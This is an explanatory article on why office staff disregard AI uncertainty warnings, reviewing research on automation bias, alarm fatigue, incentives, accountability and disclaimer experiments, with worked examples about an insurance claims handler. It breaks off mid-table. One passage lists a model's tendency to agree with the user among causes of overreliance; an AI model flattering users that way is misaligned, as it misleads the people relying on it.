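# Why staff ignore AI uncertainty warnings, and what training, incentives and workplace rules can change

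## What an uncertainty warning asks of staff, and what counts as ignoring it

AI tools for office work commonly carry a notice that their answers may be wrong. An uncertainty warning is any such message, whether it covers everything the tool produces or a single answer. Employers tend to expect staff to read the warning and check what needs checking, but staff often do not. Researchers began studying the reasons long before chatbots existed, mostly in work on cockpit automation, alarms and hospital prescribing software, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

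For example, a claims handler at an insurance company might use the company's AI assistant to draft a reply to a customer who has asked how long he has to report a burst pipe. The draft is courteous and well organised, but it gives him 60 days when the policy allows 30. The chat window has a notice in small type at the bottom that AI content may be incorrect. She reads the draft for tone and sends it.

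The sent email alone doesn't show whether it is fair to say she ignored the warning, though most people would say she did. That depends on whether she had any doubt about the deadline, whether she looked it up and misread the policy, and how many hundreds of earlier drafts had carried the same warning and been fine.

### Four kinds of warning

The line under the handler's chat window is a standing disclaimer, a warning that is always there and is the same for every output. According to a Microsoft notice to administrators, the one at the bottom of each Copilot chat reads, "AI-generated content may be incorrect." Late in 2025, Microsoft announced a control that lets employers put the disclaimer in bold and add their own link, for instance to the company's AI policy, and assured administrators that the line would always be visible (Microsoft, 2025). Taken literally, a standing disclaimer means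 that staff should check everything, but in practice they have to decide what to check without any help from the disclaimer.

A case-specific warning applies to one output. It may be a low confidence score, a highlight on the words the model is least sure of, or a statement that no source supports the answer. A mark on "60 days" would have shown the handler where to look. But such a mark is hard to produce. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers still struggle to compute reliable uncertainty estimates for large language models, more so than for earlier predictive systems.

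The standard example of an interruptive alert comes from hospitals. A doctor orders a drug, a box appears with a message about the dose or an allergy, and the order cannot go through until she clicks a button or types a reason. She can do either without reading the message. Hospital software also has passive alerts, which flag a value in the text and let the order proceed.

Approval prompts come from software agents, programs that carry out a series of actions on a user's behalf. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that by default stopped for approval before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the company has since replaced that default on several plans with an automated check, partly because users were approving almost everything. Such a prompt is an uncertainty warning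 only by implication, because it comes with no claim that the command is likely to be wrong, and the user has to find out. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. They describe users having to judge both what the operation will do and whether it fits the task they delegated. Their interviewees could follow what they could see and review, such as changed files and logs, but were much less sure what the agent was doing behind the scenes. Even a user who considers the prompt carefully may therefore be guessing.

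### Doubting, checking and deciding

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates three steps that studies of AI advice often treat as one: doubting an output, verifying it, and letting the result change the decision. The handler could have failed at any of them.

She may never have doubted the draft, since invented answers are usually as fluent as correct ones. A reader can still come to doubt a draft if a detail conflicts with something she already knows, or if she has learned that these tools tend to get deadlines, figures and citations wrong. A new employee lacks the background knowledge, and an untrained one doesn't know which details to suspect. The disclaimer couldn't make up for either gap, because it had also appeared under yesterday's accurate drafts.

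She may instead have doubted the output and checked it. Verification means comparing an output with another source, and a person can attempt it and still miss the error. She might open last year's policy wording, or confirm that burst pipes are covered but not read as far as the clause on deadlines. Asking the assistant whether it is sure does not count as verification, because it involves no other source.

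People can also doubt an AI answer and still accept it. In a 2026 experiment summarised by Blanchard and colleagues, Liu and colleagues planted plausible misinformation in AI answers that 77 people were using for a quiz, an article summary and a trip plan. One habit that distinguished people who relied too heavily on the AI was accepting the false material despite hesitating over it. Some handlers who distrust the tool make the opposite mistake and delete a good draft without having found anything wrong with it, which looks like diligence in a log of rejected drafts.

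The older literature calls much of this automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output in place of one's own search and judgement. The label is useful, but it does not identify which step failed, and the remedy depends on that. A talk about AI errors might make staff doubt an answer, but it will not give them a searchable copy of the current policy or ten spare minutes to read it. The policy and the time will not help an employee who has found the discrepancy but believes she has no authority to hold the reply back. Most experiments record only the final decision, so when a warning fails, researchers usually have to guess at which step it failed.

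### Four outcomes of taking advice

Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting output that is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of automation "disuse". Ibrahim and colleagues stress that all these terms describe behaviour rather than attitude. Someone can deeply distrust the assistant and still copy out a deadline it gives because the queue is long.

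Experimenters usually measure reliance by collecting two answers, one before people see the AI's advice and one after. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people multiple-choice logic questions. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's advice, which was right on four of every six questions, and could then change their answer. The informative cases, in which either the first answer or the advice was right but not both, can end in four ways.

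| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person rightly took the advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person rightly kept their own answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

Two ratios follow, and He and colleagues report both:

- Relative positive AI reliance = good advice taken ÷ (good advice taken + good advice refused)
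- Relative positive self-reliance = bad advice refused ÷ (bad advice refused + bad advice taken)

The table leaves out cases in which the person and the AI were both right or both wrong from the start. If both began with the same answer, it is hard to tell from the final answer whether the person relied on the AI, since they may have kept their own. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the related objection that two popular measures, how often people agree with the AI and how often they switch to its answer, don't account for whether the AI was right.

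A warning can reduce overreliance and still make staff less accurate, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a person and an AI tool disagree in 60 cases, and the AI is right in 40 of them and the person in the other 20. With no warning, she accepts the AI's answer 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. She accepts 32 of the 40 right answers and rejects 4 of the 20 wrong ones, so she ends up right in 36 cases. A stern warning then lowers her acceptance to 50% for right and wrong answers alike. Overreliance falls, because she accepts 10 wrong answers instead of 16, and researchers who measured nothing else would call the warning a success. But under-reliance rises, because she rejects 20 right answers instead of 8, and she is now right in only 30 cases. If the warning had lowered her acceptance of only the wrong answers to 50%, she would have been right in 42.

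So lowering acceptance helps only under certain conditions. The blunt warning would have helped if the AI had been wrong in most of the disagreements. When the tool is usually right and the person is not especially good at telling when it is wrong, making her warier loses more correct answers than it saves. The effect also depends on who receives the warning. He and colleagues found that participants who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI too little, so making such people more suspicious is likely to hurt their results.

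The same arithmetic can make a measure that raises acceptance look better than it is, because when advice is mostly right, people score higher by accepting more of it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding explanations to AI advice improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But explanations raised acceptance by a similar amount whether the advice was right or wrong, as far as the data could show, and participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%).

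These measures apply imperfectly to the workplace. Employees rarely write down a first answer before they consult the tool, and the claims handler never had one because she received the draft before she had thought about the deadline. A draft can also be partly right. Hers had the right tone, the right cover and one wrong number, so the proper response was to correct it, which doesn't fit a choice between accepting and rejecting. The participants also differ, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

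### Why a high dismissal rate does not prove carelessness

Warning systems make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a warning on a correct output, and a miss is a wrong output with no warning. Positive predictive value is the share of warnings that are on wrong outputs.

Suppose the assistant drafts 1,000 replies in a month and 50 contain a mistake. A case-specific flag appears on 40 of those 50 and on 95 of the 950 correct drafts. It misses 10 faulty drafts, and its positive predictive value is about 30% (40 of 135 flags), so a handler who investigates every flag finds nothing wrong about seven times in ten. The standing disclaimer appears on all 1,000 drafts, so it misses no faulty drafts, but its positive predictive value is 5%.

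Next year's model makes only 10 mistakes in 1,000 drafts. If the flag is as sensitive as before, it now catches 8 of them and marks 99 sound drafts, so its positive predictive value falls to about 7% even though the flag itself is no worse. Parasuraman and Riley blamed this neglect of the base rate, meaning how common the problem is, for many of the false alarms that lead people to stop using automation. This should concern anyone adding warnings to AI tools that keep improving.

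A person who dismisses most warnings of this kind may be judging them well. The clearest evidence comes from a Seoul emergency department, where Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, had clinicians review the patient records behind 382 drug alerts. Doctors had overridden 92.9% of the alerts, but only 28 (7.3%) were relevant to the patient, and the reviewers judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate.

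However, the doctors disregarded 15 of the 28 alerts that mattered. A doctor who ignored all 382 alerts without reading them would have scored about as well overall, because 354 called for no change. How staff respond to correct warnings is a more useful measure, but it is usually the hardest to get because someone has to establish afterwards which warnings were correct. Even in this study, reviewers agreed only moderately on whether an alert was relevant, and less on whether the response was appropriate. The study also covered a single department and selected alerts that doctors often overrode, so its percentages don't represent hospitals in general. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2% across 23 studies.

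Part of that spread may come from differences in what people count as an override. An earlier study by the same Seoul group used only the computer log and put the override rate at 61.9%. In the later study, Park and colleagues also counted cases in which the doctor withdrew the order and then prescribed the same thing within 48 hours. By that definition, at least 155 of the 182 sampled alerts that the log recorded as heeded were overrides. The alerts were also passive, so a doctor who considered the message and disagreed left the same record as one who never saw it.

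The word "override" is also ambiguous. In hospital research, a doctor overrides an alert by leaving her order unchanged, which means disregarding a warning. In experiments on AI advice, a participant overrides the AI by rejecting its answer, and may well do so because they heeded a warning. With approval prompts, the careless response is to click "approve", but a high approval rate doesn't show that a developer has stopped reading, because an attentive developer will also approve nearly every command if the agent proposes only harmless ones.

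### What belongs to the organisation

Research on overreliance has focused on the tool and the person using it. Ibrahim and colleagues sort the causes of overreliance into features of the model (a confident tone, a tendency to agree with the user), of the system around it (explanations, interface design) and of the user (experience, cognitive biases). They have no separate category for the employer, but briefly mention that people lack time to evaluate outputs and that some organisations treat AI systems as authoritative.

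Organisational factors are the conditions an employer or team sets around the tool, as opposed to what appears on the screen. They include workload, meaning how many drafts the handler must clear in an hour and how many warnings she sees while doing so. Alert fatigue, the decline in people's response as they receive more alerts or see the same ones repeated, is partly organisational because somebody decides which alerts to switch on. Training is another factor, and covers where the tool fails and how to check it. Some employers also set usage targets, which require or reward a certain amount of AI use and may give an employee a reason to accept a draft she would otherwise have rewritten.

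Accountability is the expectation of having to justify a decision, or how one reached it, to someone else. The handler might expect a supervisor to ask about a wrong deadline, to ask about her response time, or not to ask at all. Colleagues' habits also matter, if only because newcomers learn what "checking" means by watching them. An organisation can find out how its staff behave by running a reliance drill, which means planting errors in AI output to see whether anyone catches them.

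The boundary with screen design is not always sharp, but it is clear enough to use. Microsoft's bold type is a design feature that an employer chooses to switch on, and a link to the employer's AI policy is only as useful as the policy. The practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied scrutinised their agents more or less closely depending on trust, the importance of the task, the consequences of an action and time pressure. Employers have a good deal of control over time pressure.

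## Theories of why a sensible employee disregards a warning

Economists, psychologists and sociologists have offered at least five explanations in which an employee has an understandable reason to ignore a warning. Checking may take more effort than it is worth to her, the warnings may usually be false, her targets may reward something else, nobody may ask how she decided, or skipping the check may never have done any harm that she could see. More than one of these may hold in the same office, but they lead to different predictions about what would get her to check. Employers often treat an ignored warning as a lapse of attention instead, and send a reminder.

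### Checking that costs more than it returns

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that computer users have some reason to pick weak passwords and click through certificate warnings, habits often blamed on laziness in the security field. He thought users implicitly weigh the effort of following advice against the harm it would prevent. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours recovering. That averages six minutes per user a year, or just under a second a day, so any daily precaution that takes longer than that takes more time than the attack does. Users often have even less to lose, because banks usually refund stolen money.

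Similarly, the claims handler does the checking, while her employer, like the bank, bears most of the loss when a wrong answer goes out. However, a check at work can be well worth making for the firm but not for the person who has to do it, whereas Herley estimated that most security advice cost more than it saved even when he counted everyone's losses.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the insurer's assistant again writes 1,000 drafts, 50 of them wrong, but has a noisier flag than before. The flag appears on 40 of the 50 wrong drafts and 190 of the 950 right ones, so about 17% of the 230 flags mark actual errors. If each check takes 10 minutes, following up every flag takes 2,300 minutes and finds 40 errors, or 57.5 minutes per error. An error that gets through takes up 300 minutes of the firm's time in complaints and corrections, but only 30 minutes of the handler's. The firm wants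 her to check because 57.5 minutes of checking saves it 300, but she skips the check because it would save her only 30.

A check is worthwhile when the chance that the warning is real (its positive predictive value), multiplied by the loss the check would prevent, exceeds the cost of checking. The firm therefore benefits from checking any warning with a positive predictive value above 3.3% (10 ÷ 300), while the handler benefits only above 33% (10 ÷ 30). When the true figure lies between the two, as 17% does, a firm that leaves the decision to her will get fewer checks than it wants.

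The employer can close the gap either by cutting false alarms from 20% to 5% of correct drafts or by raising her share of the loss to 60 minutes, for instance by having her handle complaints about her own replies.

| | Flags per 1,000 drafts | Checking time per error found | Her loss per uncaught error | Does checking pay for her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 230 | 57.5 minutes | 30 minutes | No |
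| Fewer false alarms | 87.5 | about 22 minutes | 30 minutes | Yes |
| Larger share of the loss | 230 | 57.5 minutes | 60 minutes | Yes, barely |

These calculations depend most on the assumption that a check always finds the error. If she finds only four in five errors, each one takes about 72 minutes of checking to find with the old flag and about 27 with the better one. Reducing false alarms would still make checking worthwhile for her, but having her bear the larger share of the loss would not. If she finds only half the errors, neither remedy would make checking worthwhile for her, although the firm would still want her to check.

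The example also assumes that the better flag catches as many errors as the old one. Developers often reduce false alarms by making a flag stricter, which also makes it miss some real errors. If the flag caught only 20 errors and marked 5% of correct drafts, she would spend about 34 minutes checking for each error found, and she would go back to skipping the checks. The other assumptions are that she knows these figures, that all errors are equally serious, and that every check takes the full 10 minutes. An experienced handler can probably dismiss some false flags in seconds, so following them would take less time than the table shows.

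A standing disclaimer does much worse on the same figures because it applies to all 1,000 drafts. Checking them all would take 200 minutes for each error found, nearly seven times as long as she loses to an error. Once the firm has a flag, it shouldn't want everything checked either, because the 770 unflagged drafts contain only 10 errors. Finding those would take 770 minutes each, more than twice as long as the firm loses to an error.

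### Whether anyone does the sum

Few people calculate an expected loss when they review a draft. Many psychologists attribute overreliance on AI to fast, automatic thinking. On their view, people anchor on the AI's answer, or assume it is sound because it comes with an explanation, without weighing the risks. If they are right, changing what people stand to gain or lose by checking might do little.

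Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the cost account against this view. In five experiments, 731 online participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was generally right four times in five. In some conditions it also drew its route on the maze. When its answer was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the error.

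People accepted more wrong suggestions when checking took more work. With no route drawn, overreliance was higher in medium mazes than in small ones. Drawing the route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, presumably because following a line is much less work than solving the maze. It made no detectable difference in small mazes, where people hardly needed help, or in medium ones, where the researchers had expected one. Written directions ("left, up, right") helped no more than no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

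A larger bonus also reduced the number of wrong suggestions people accepted, in a fourth experiment where 114 people solved some of the mazes for 1 cent each and the rest for 50 cents each. The last experiment let people give up part of their pay for an explanation, to measure how much they valued saving effort. They gave up more for a drawn route than for written directions, and more in medium mazes than in small ones.

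Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice, though one that people may make without being aware of it. They answer the objection by saying that nobody has to do any arithmetic. They claim only that, across many people, behaviour shifts towards whichever strategy takes less effort or brings more reward. That shift would be enough for an employer, and the maze results support the claim. The results don't rule out habit, however, because a habit built up from past effort and reward would respond in much the same way. If the insurer improved its flag, a handler who was weighing effort against reward would start following it as soon as she heard, while one acting on habit might go on dismissing it for weeks.

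The reply also leaves out people who never doubt the output, since they never decide whether to check it. The maze participants had practised with the AI and received feedback on its mistakes, so they knew it could be wrong. They also worked for small sums on puzzles with one right answer, and the drawn route always revealed the error. A language model's draft rarely comes with anything so easy to follow, which suggests that checking most office text still takes a lot of effort.

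If employees ignore warnings because checking takes more effort than it seems worth, they should check more when an employer makes checking quicker, raises the share of warnings that flag real errors, or gives employees more to lose from a mistake. Sterner wording that changes none of these should have little effect.

### False alarms and trust in silence

People who have met many false alarms respond less to the next one. Breznitz described this as the cry-wolf effect in the 1980s. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993) tried to measure it by interrupting 138 students during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The rest responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

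Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true, a person who ignores all of them is right 75% of the time, while a person who responds to a random quarter of them is right 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). Ignoring every alarm is therefore the better policy as long as a missed problem does no more harm than a wasted response, but in a hospital or a power station it may do far more.

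Later work only partly confirmed the matching pattern. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) had students run a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while an alarm flagged containers as faulty. The share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%. In the first experiment, students had no way to check an alarm, and their average response rate rose with the share of true alarms, much as matching would predict. But individuals varied widely. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some but not others, and three responded to nearly all.

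In the second experiment, the students could check an alarm in about eight seconds by looking at the underlying data, and the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. They checked most alarms even in the group where 90% were false, but they got less of their other work done. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, they placed about 61 supply orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. When Manzey and colleagues nearly doubled the time a check took, the students checked only slightly less. When they added a third task instead, ignoring reappeared in the group with the fewest true alarms, where three of the 12 students disregarded more than 90% of alarms.

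These results fit poorly with a simple version of the cost account, which predicts that the students would check less when alarms were nearly always false, and that checking would drop more clearly when it took longer. The students seem to have minded missing a real fault more than acting on a false alarm, although both errors lost them the same number of points. They did check less once they were busy enough. For an office, this suggests that a poor flag does the most damage when staff have no quick way to check it or too much else to do. But the students' check always gave the right answer, and each student took part for only about an hour, so the results may not show how staff would behave over a year.

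People also draw conclusions when a system gives no warning. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which is acting on a warning when it appears, from reliance, which is taking no action when it doesn't. "Trusting silence" is a clearer term for the second here, because research on AI advice usually uses "reliance" more broadly. In principle, false alarms should weaken people's response to warnings, and missed problems should weaken their trust in silence.

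Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that false alarms made people both slower to respond to alarms and less trusting of silence. They asked 32 students to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge for faults. The four groups had no alarm, a perfect alarm, an alarm that often sounded falsely but never missed a fault, or an alarm that missed most faults but never sounded falsely. Students with many false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect alarm. They also steered worse while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge, even though silence always meant that nothing was wrong. Missed faults reduced trust in silence but did not slow the response to an alarm. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false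 alarms more than misses, and that false alarms damage their general opinion of the system. However, each group had only about eight students, and Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover, so it remains unclear whether false alarms also reduce trust in silence.

When an AI tool flags some drafts, staff may assume the rest are safe. In the insurer's example, 10 faulty drafts carry no flag. If Meyer's distinction holds, false flags make the handler slower to look at flagged drafts but don't reduce her trust in unflagged ones. If Dixon and colleagues are right, she also starts checking unflagged drafts, which may catch some of the 10 errors but takes time from her other work.

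Staff may also be slow to notice when a flag improves. Dixon and colleagues told their students after every trial whether they had answered correctly. The handler gets no such feedback, and once she stops opening flagged drafts she has no way to learn that more of the flags are now correct. If the false-alarm account is right, a better flag will raise checking only after staff have seen it be right for themselves or have been given credible figures on its accuracy. Even then, people may not adjust fully. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* describes students who adapted only partly to how informative a warning was and kept responding to an uninformative one.

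### Targets that count output but not checking

*On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (Kerr, 1975) describes another insurance office, which wanted its staff to pay health claims accurately and judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they received too little but generally kept quiet when they received too much. The company also measured how many claims it paid within two days, and writing to a doctor for clarification took time. New staff soon learned to pay claims when in doubt.

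Holmström and Milgrom formalized the idea in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employee divides her effort between tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. She will work on two competing tasks only if a little more effort on either brings her the same return. A bonus for drafts sent therefore discourages checking, even if the bonus scheme has no rule about checking, because reading the policy document takes time away from the next draft. The model allows for people who would do some careful work on a flat salary, but a strong enough bonus for speed can draw them away from that as well.

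One of its conclusions, which surprised many economists, is that an employer who can't measure checking may do better to weaken or remove the reward for output than to add another reward. The employer can also split the job, so that the person who checks the drafts has no target for sending them.

If this account is right, checking will fall when a company introduces an output or usage target, even if the warnings, the tool and the staff's knowledge stay the same. Giving staff spare time will achieve little on its own while the target stands, because they will spend it on whatever the company counts. The insurer's figures treated all the handler's minutes as equal. If a target makes each minute of checking as burdensome to her as two ordinary minutes, the burden of finding an error rises from 57.5 minutes to the equivalent of 115, and making her bear 60 minutes of the loss no longer persuades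 her to check.

### When having to answer for a decision helps

Managers often respond to careless work by making someone accountable for it. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of psychological experiments, found that accountability improves thinking only under fairly specific conditions. People think hardest, and are most critical of their own reasoning, when they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. That person should also be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how they reached the decision than in how it turned out.

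Without those conditions, people tend to move towards the audience's view if they know it, or look for ways to defend what they did if they have already committed themselves. Even well-timed accountability can backfire when people don't know which information matters, because they may give weight to irrelevant details to seem thorough.

If the handler knows that her manager championed the assistant and she has to justify rejecting a draft to him, she may accept more of what it writes, right or wrong. If he asks about the deadline only after a complaint, she will probably argue that the draft looked fine. On this theory, it would be better to tell her in advance that a colleague who knows the policies will pick a few replies at random and ask how she confirmed the facts in them.

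On the cost account, an employee has more reason to check whenever an error would have worse consequences for her. Lerner and Tetlock's conditions suggest that a penalty for bad outcomes may instead lead her to protect herself. She might keep a record that the tool gave her the wrong figure, or she might write every reply herself, which would reduce overreliance but waste many good drafts. Much of the research Lerner and Tetlock reviewed used short laboratory tasks in which people answered to someone they would never meet again. An employee has to keep working with her manager and usually has a good idea of his views, so the conditions that help may be harder to create at work.

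### Shortcuts that do no visible harm

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA decided to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, when a joint in one of its booster rockets failed and seven people died. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging the rubber rings that sealed those joints, which the design was not supposed to allow. But the shuttles kept coming back. After each flight the engineers analysed the damage and judged it acceptable, and that judgement became the starting point for the next one. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

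The difference between her explanation and the cost account matters for remedies. Vaughan argued that managers had largely followed the rules, rather than knowingly trading safety for the launch schedule as many people assumed. By 1986, she argued, they no longer saw flying with damaged seals as a deviation. People in that position have no temptation to resist, since they think they are doing the job properly.

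It also differs from the cry-wolf effect, in which people learn from warnings that turn out to be false. Here the warning is true, but staff usually see no consequence when they ignore it. The customer with the burst pipe may report it within a week and never discover that the 60 days in his letter should have been 30. If one wrong reply in 50 leads to a complaint, a team that sends all 1,000 drafts unchecked will send 50 errors and hear about one. The team could reasonably conclude that the assistant rarely makes mistakes.

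If Vaughan's account applies, we would expect staff to check less the longer it has been since the last visible harm, even if the error rate and the effort a check takes have not changed. They would check more after hearing about an incident, then less again. Newcomers would copy the team's habits within weeks, whatever their induction course taught them. The evidence is a detailed history of one organisation, reconstructed after a disaster. Hindsight makes the steps that led to a disaster easier to identify than similar steps that did not. NASA's engineers also debated the seals at length, whereas staff in a claims office may never discuss a skipped check. That difference could make the drift faster, or it could mean that a different process is involved.

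### Where the explanations disagree

The insurer could help to tell these accounts apart by giving each handler an extra half-hour a day and changing nothing else. The accounts based on checking time and false alarms predict that handlers would then check more, as in the chemical plant, where people went back to ignoring warnings only under the heavier workload. If handlers instead used the half-hour to send more replies, that would point to the target as the reason they ignore warnings.

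Or suppose the insurer cuts false flags from 20% to 5% of correct drafts, so that finding an error is less trouble for the handler than missing it, and tells everyone the new figures. Staff who had decided that checking wasn't worth the trouble, or who had been put off by false alarms, should start opening flagged drafts again. Staff who have come to regard unchecked drafts as normal may keep ignoring the flags, because they had stopped seeing a reason to act on them even though they never thought they were false.

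How handlers respond to penalties can distinguish the cost account from Lerner and Tetlock's. The cost account gains support if a penalty for each error makes handlers check more without rejecting more good drafts. It loses support if they mainly reject more drafts of every kind. A log that recorded only uncaught errors would show an improvement in both cases.

Employers rarely change one thing at a time. A reliance drill, for example, gives staff some warnings that are certain to be real, shows them errors they would otherwise never hear about, and usually leads someone to ask how they missed those errors. Each of these effects could make staff check more, so a successful drill would help the employer without showing which explanation was right.

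## Experiments on the warnings themselves

An employer can reword or move a warning cheaply, without changing anyone's workload, targets or training. In their 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to deploy, but have the weakest and most mixed effects of those they examined. They are more hopeful about cues that name the kinds of question an AI system tends to get wrong, although few experiments have tested such cues.

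The review also shows that researchers have rarely studied what happens between a warning and a decision. All 18 studies in its table examine whether people relied on AI output, but only six examine verification, two examine doubt, and none examines both. The case for naming weak spots also lacks evidence that people look more closely at an answer because of its subject, since no study compared an error-prone subject with a safer one.

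### Warnings that cover every answer

The standard chatbot disclaimer made no measurable difference to how often a group of medical students changed their diagnoses. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year students three short cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students saw feedback attributed to ChatGPT that favoured the other, and could switch. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent warning that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." These students switched 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for the rest.

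The title overstates this result. Students gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people typically give an adviser in such experiments, so the warning had little to reduce. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already about as low as it could go. They also wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so the advice was never plainly wrong. The trial therefore tested whether a disclaimer makes people take less advice, not whether it helps them catch errors. The estimate was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a halving of the odds of switching to more than a doubling.

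The one hint of an effect was in students' explanations rather than their decisions. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who had seen the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).

A stronger appeal to be sceptical did no better. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) reports four experiments with 61 people in a laboratory and 70 online. Participants sorted geometric shapes into two types, or judged whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated. They worked alone in the first session and with advice from a simulated AI in the second. The AI's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then recovered. Before the second session, both groups heard that the AI was very good but made some errors, and that they should use it. One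 group also heard that human intuition was a useful guide to the AI's errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

Peters and Scharlau measured performance with d′, which is zero for someone guessing and rises as a person gets better at telling the two categories apart. The AI's help raised d′ by 0.89 in the neutral group and 0.85 in the sceptical group. When the advice was right, the sceptical group gained slightly less from it (1.4 against 1.5). When the advice was wrong, both groups did worse than they had alone, by 0.68 in the neutral group and 0.64 in the sceptical group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only one of the four experiments favoured the sceptical instruction. The comparison was demanding because even the neutral group knew that the AI made mistakes.

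Participants noticed when the AI got worse and reported trusting it less. Peters told TRR 318, the Paderborn research programme behind the study, that their trust never fully recovered, even after the AI's accuracy did. But they performed as well with its advice after its accuracy recovered as they had before it fell, which suggests that they went back to using it in much the same way. Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. An employer who surveyed staff after a campaign about AI errors could therefore find them much warier of AI but see no change in the work they send out.

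Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) reported the best result for a general warning in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They recruited 400 online workers to answer two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered each question, saw advice written by GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers randomly assigned whether the advice was good or bad. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify the information because the chatbot might not know the full context.

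On the logic questions, people who saw no warning followed good advice 66% of the time and rejected bad advice 44% of the time. With the disclaimer, those figures were 71% and 56%. Bo and colleagues divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. A ratio of 1 would mean that people could not tell good advice from bad. The disclaimer raised the ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04), and none of the other interventions they tried had a statistically significant effect on it. However, the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars. The researchers made a dozen such comparisons across both tasks, so one result at p = 0.04 could easily be luck. The disclaimer also did not significantly raise the share of correct final answers.

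If the effect is real, the most likely explanation is that some participants who saw the disclaimer reconsidered the argument. They did not verify the advice as the disclaimer suggested, because the researchers had asked them not to consult anything outside the experiment. They also spent about as long on the advice as people who saw no warning. Blanchard and colleagues cite this experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, but the results for the disclaimer, if anything, suggest the opposite. It changed what people did on the logic questions without significantly lowering their ratings of how accurate the advice seemed.

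Peters and Scharlau suggest that repetition matters, because Bo and colleagues attached the warning to every answer, while Peters and Scharlau gave theirs once, in advance. But repetition can't be the whole reason a disclaimer worked here and not on the medical students, whose warning also accompanied the feedback. A larger difference is that Bo's participants had more room to improve. Without a warning, they followed 56% of the bad advice on the logic questions, whereas the students switched diagnosis only 15% of the time. The claims handler who reads drafts for tone and sends them is more like Bo's participants in that respect.

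### Answers that sound unsure

A chatbot can also express doubt in the answer itself. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reported the first large experiment on this, using answers that Microsoft's Copilot had written in July 2023. In it, 404 online workers answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on four. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but". Participants could look up anything they liked.

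| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | not applicable | 74.2% |

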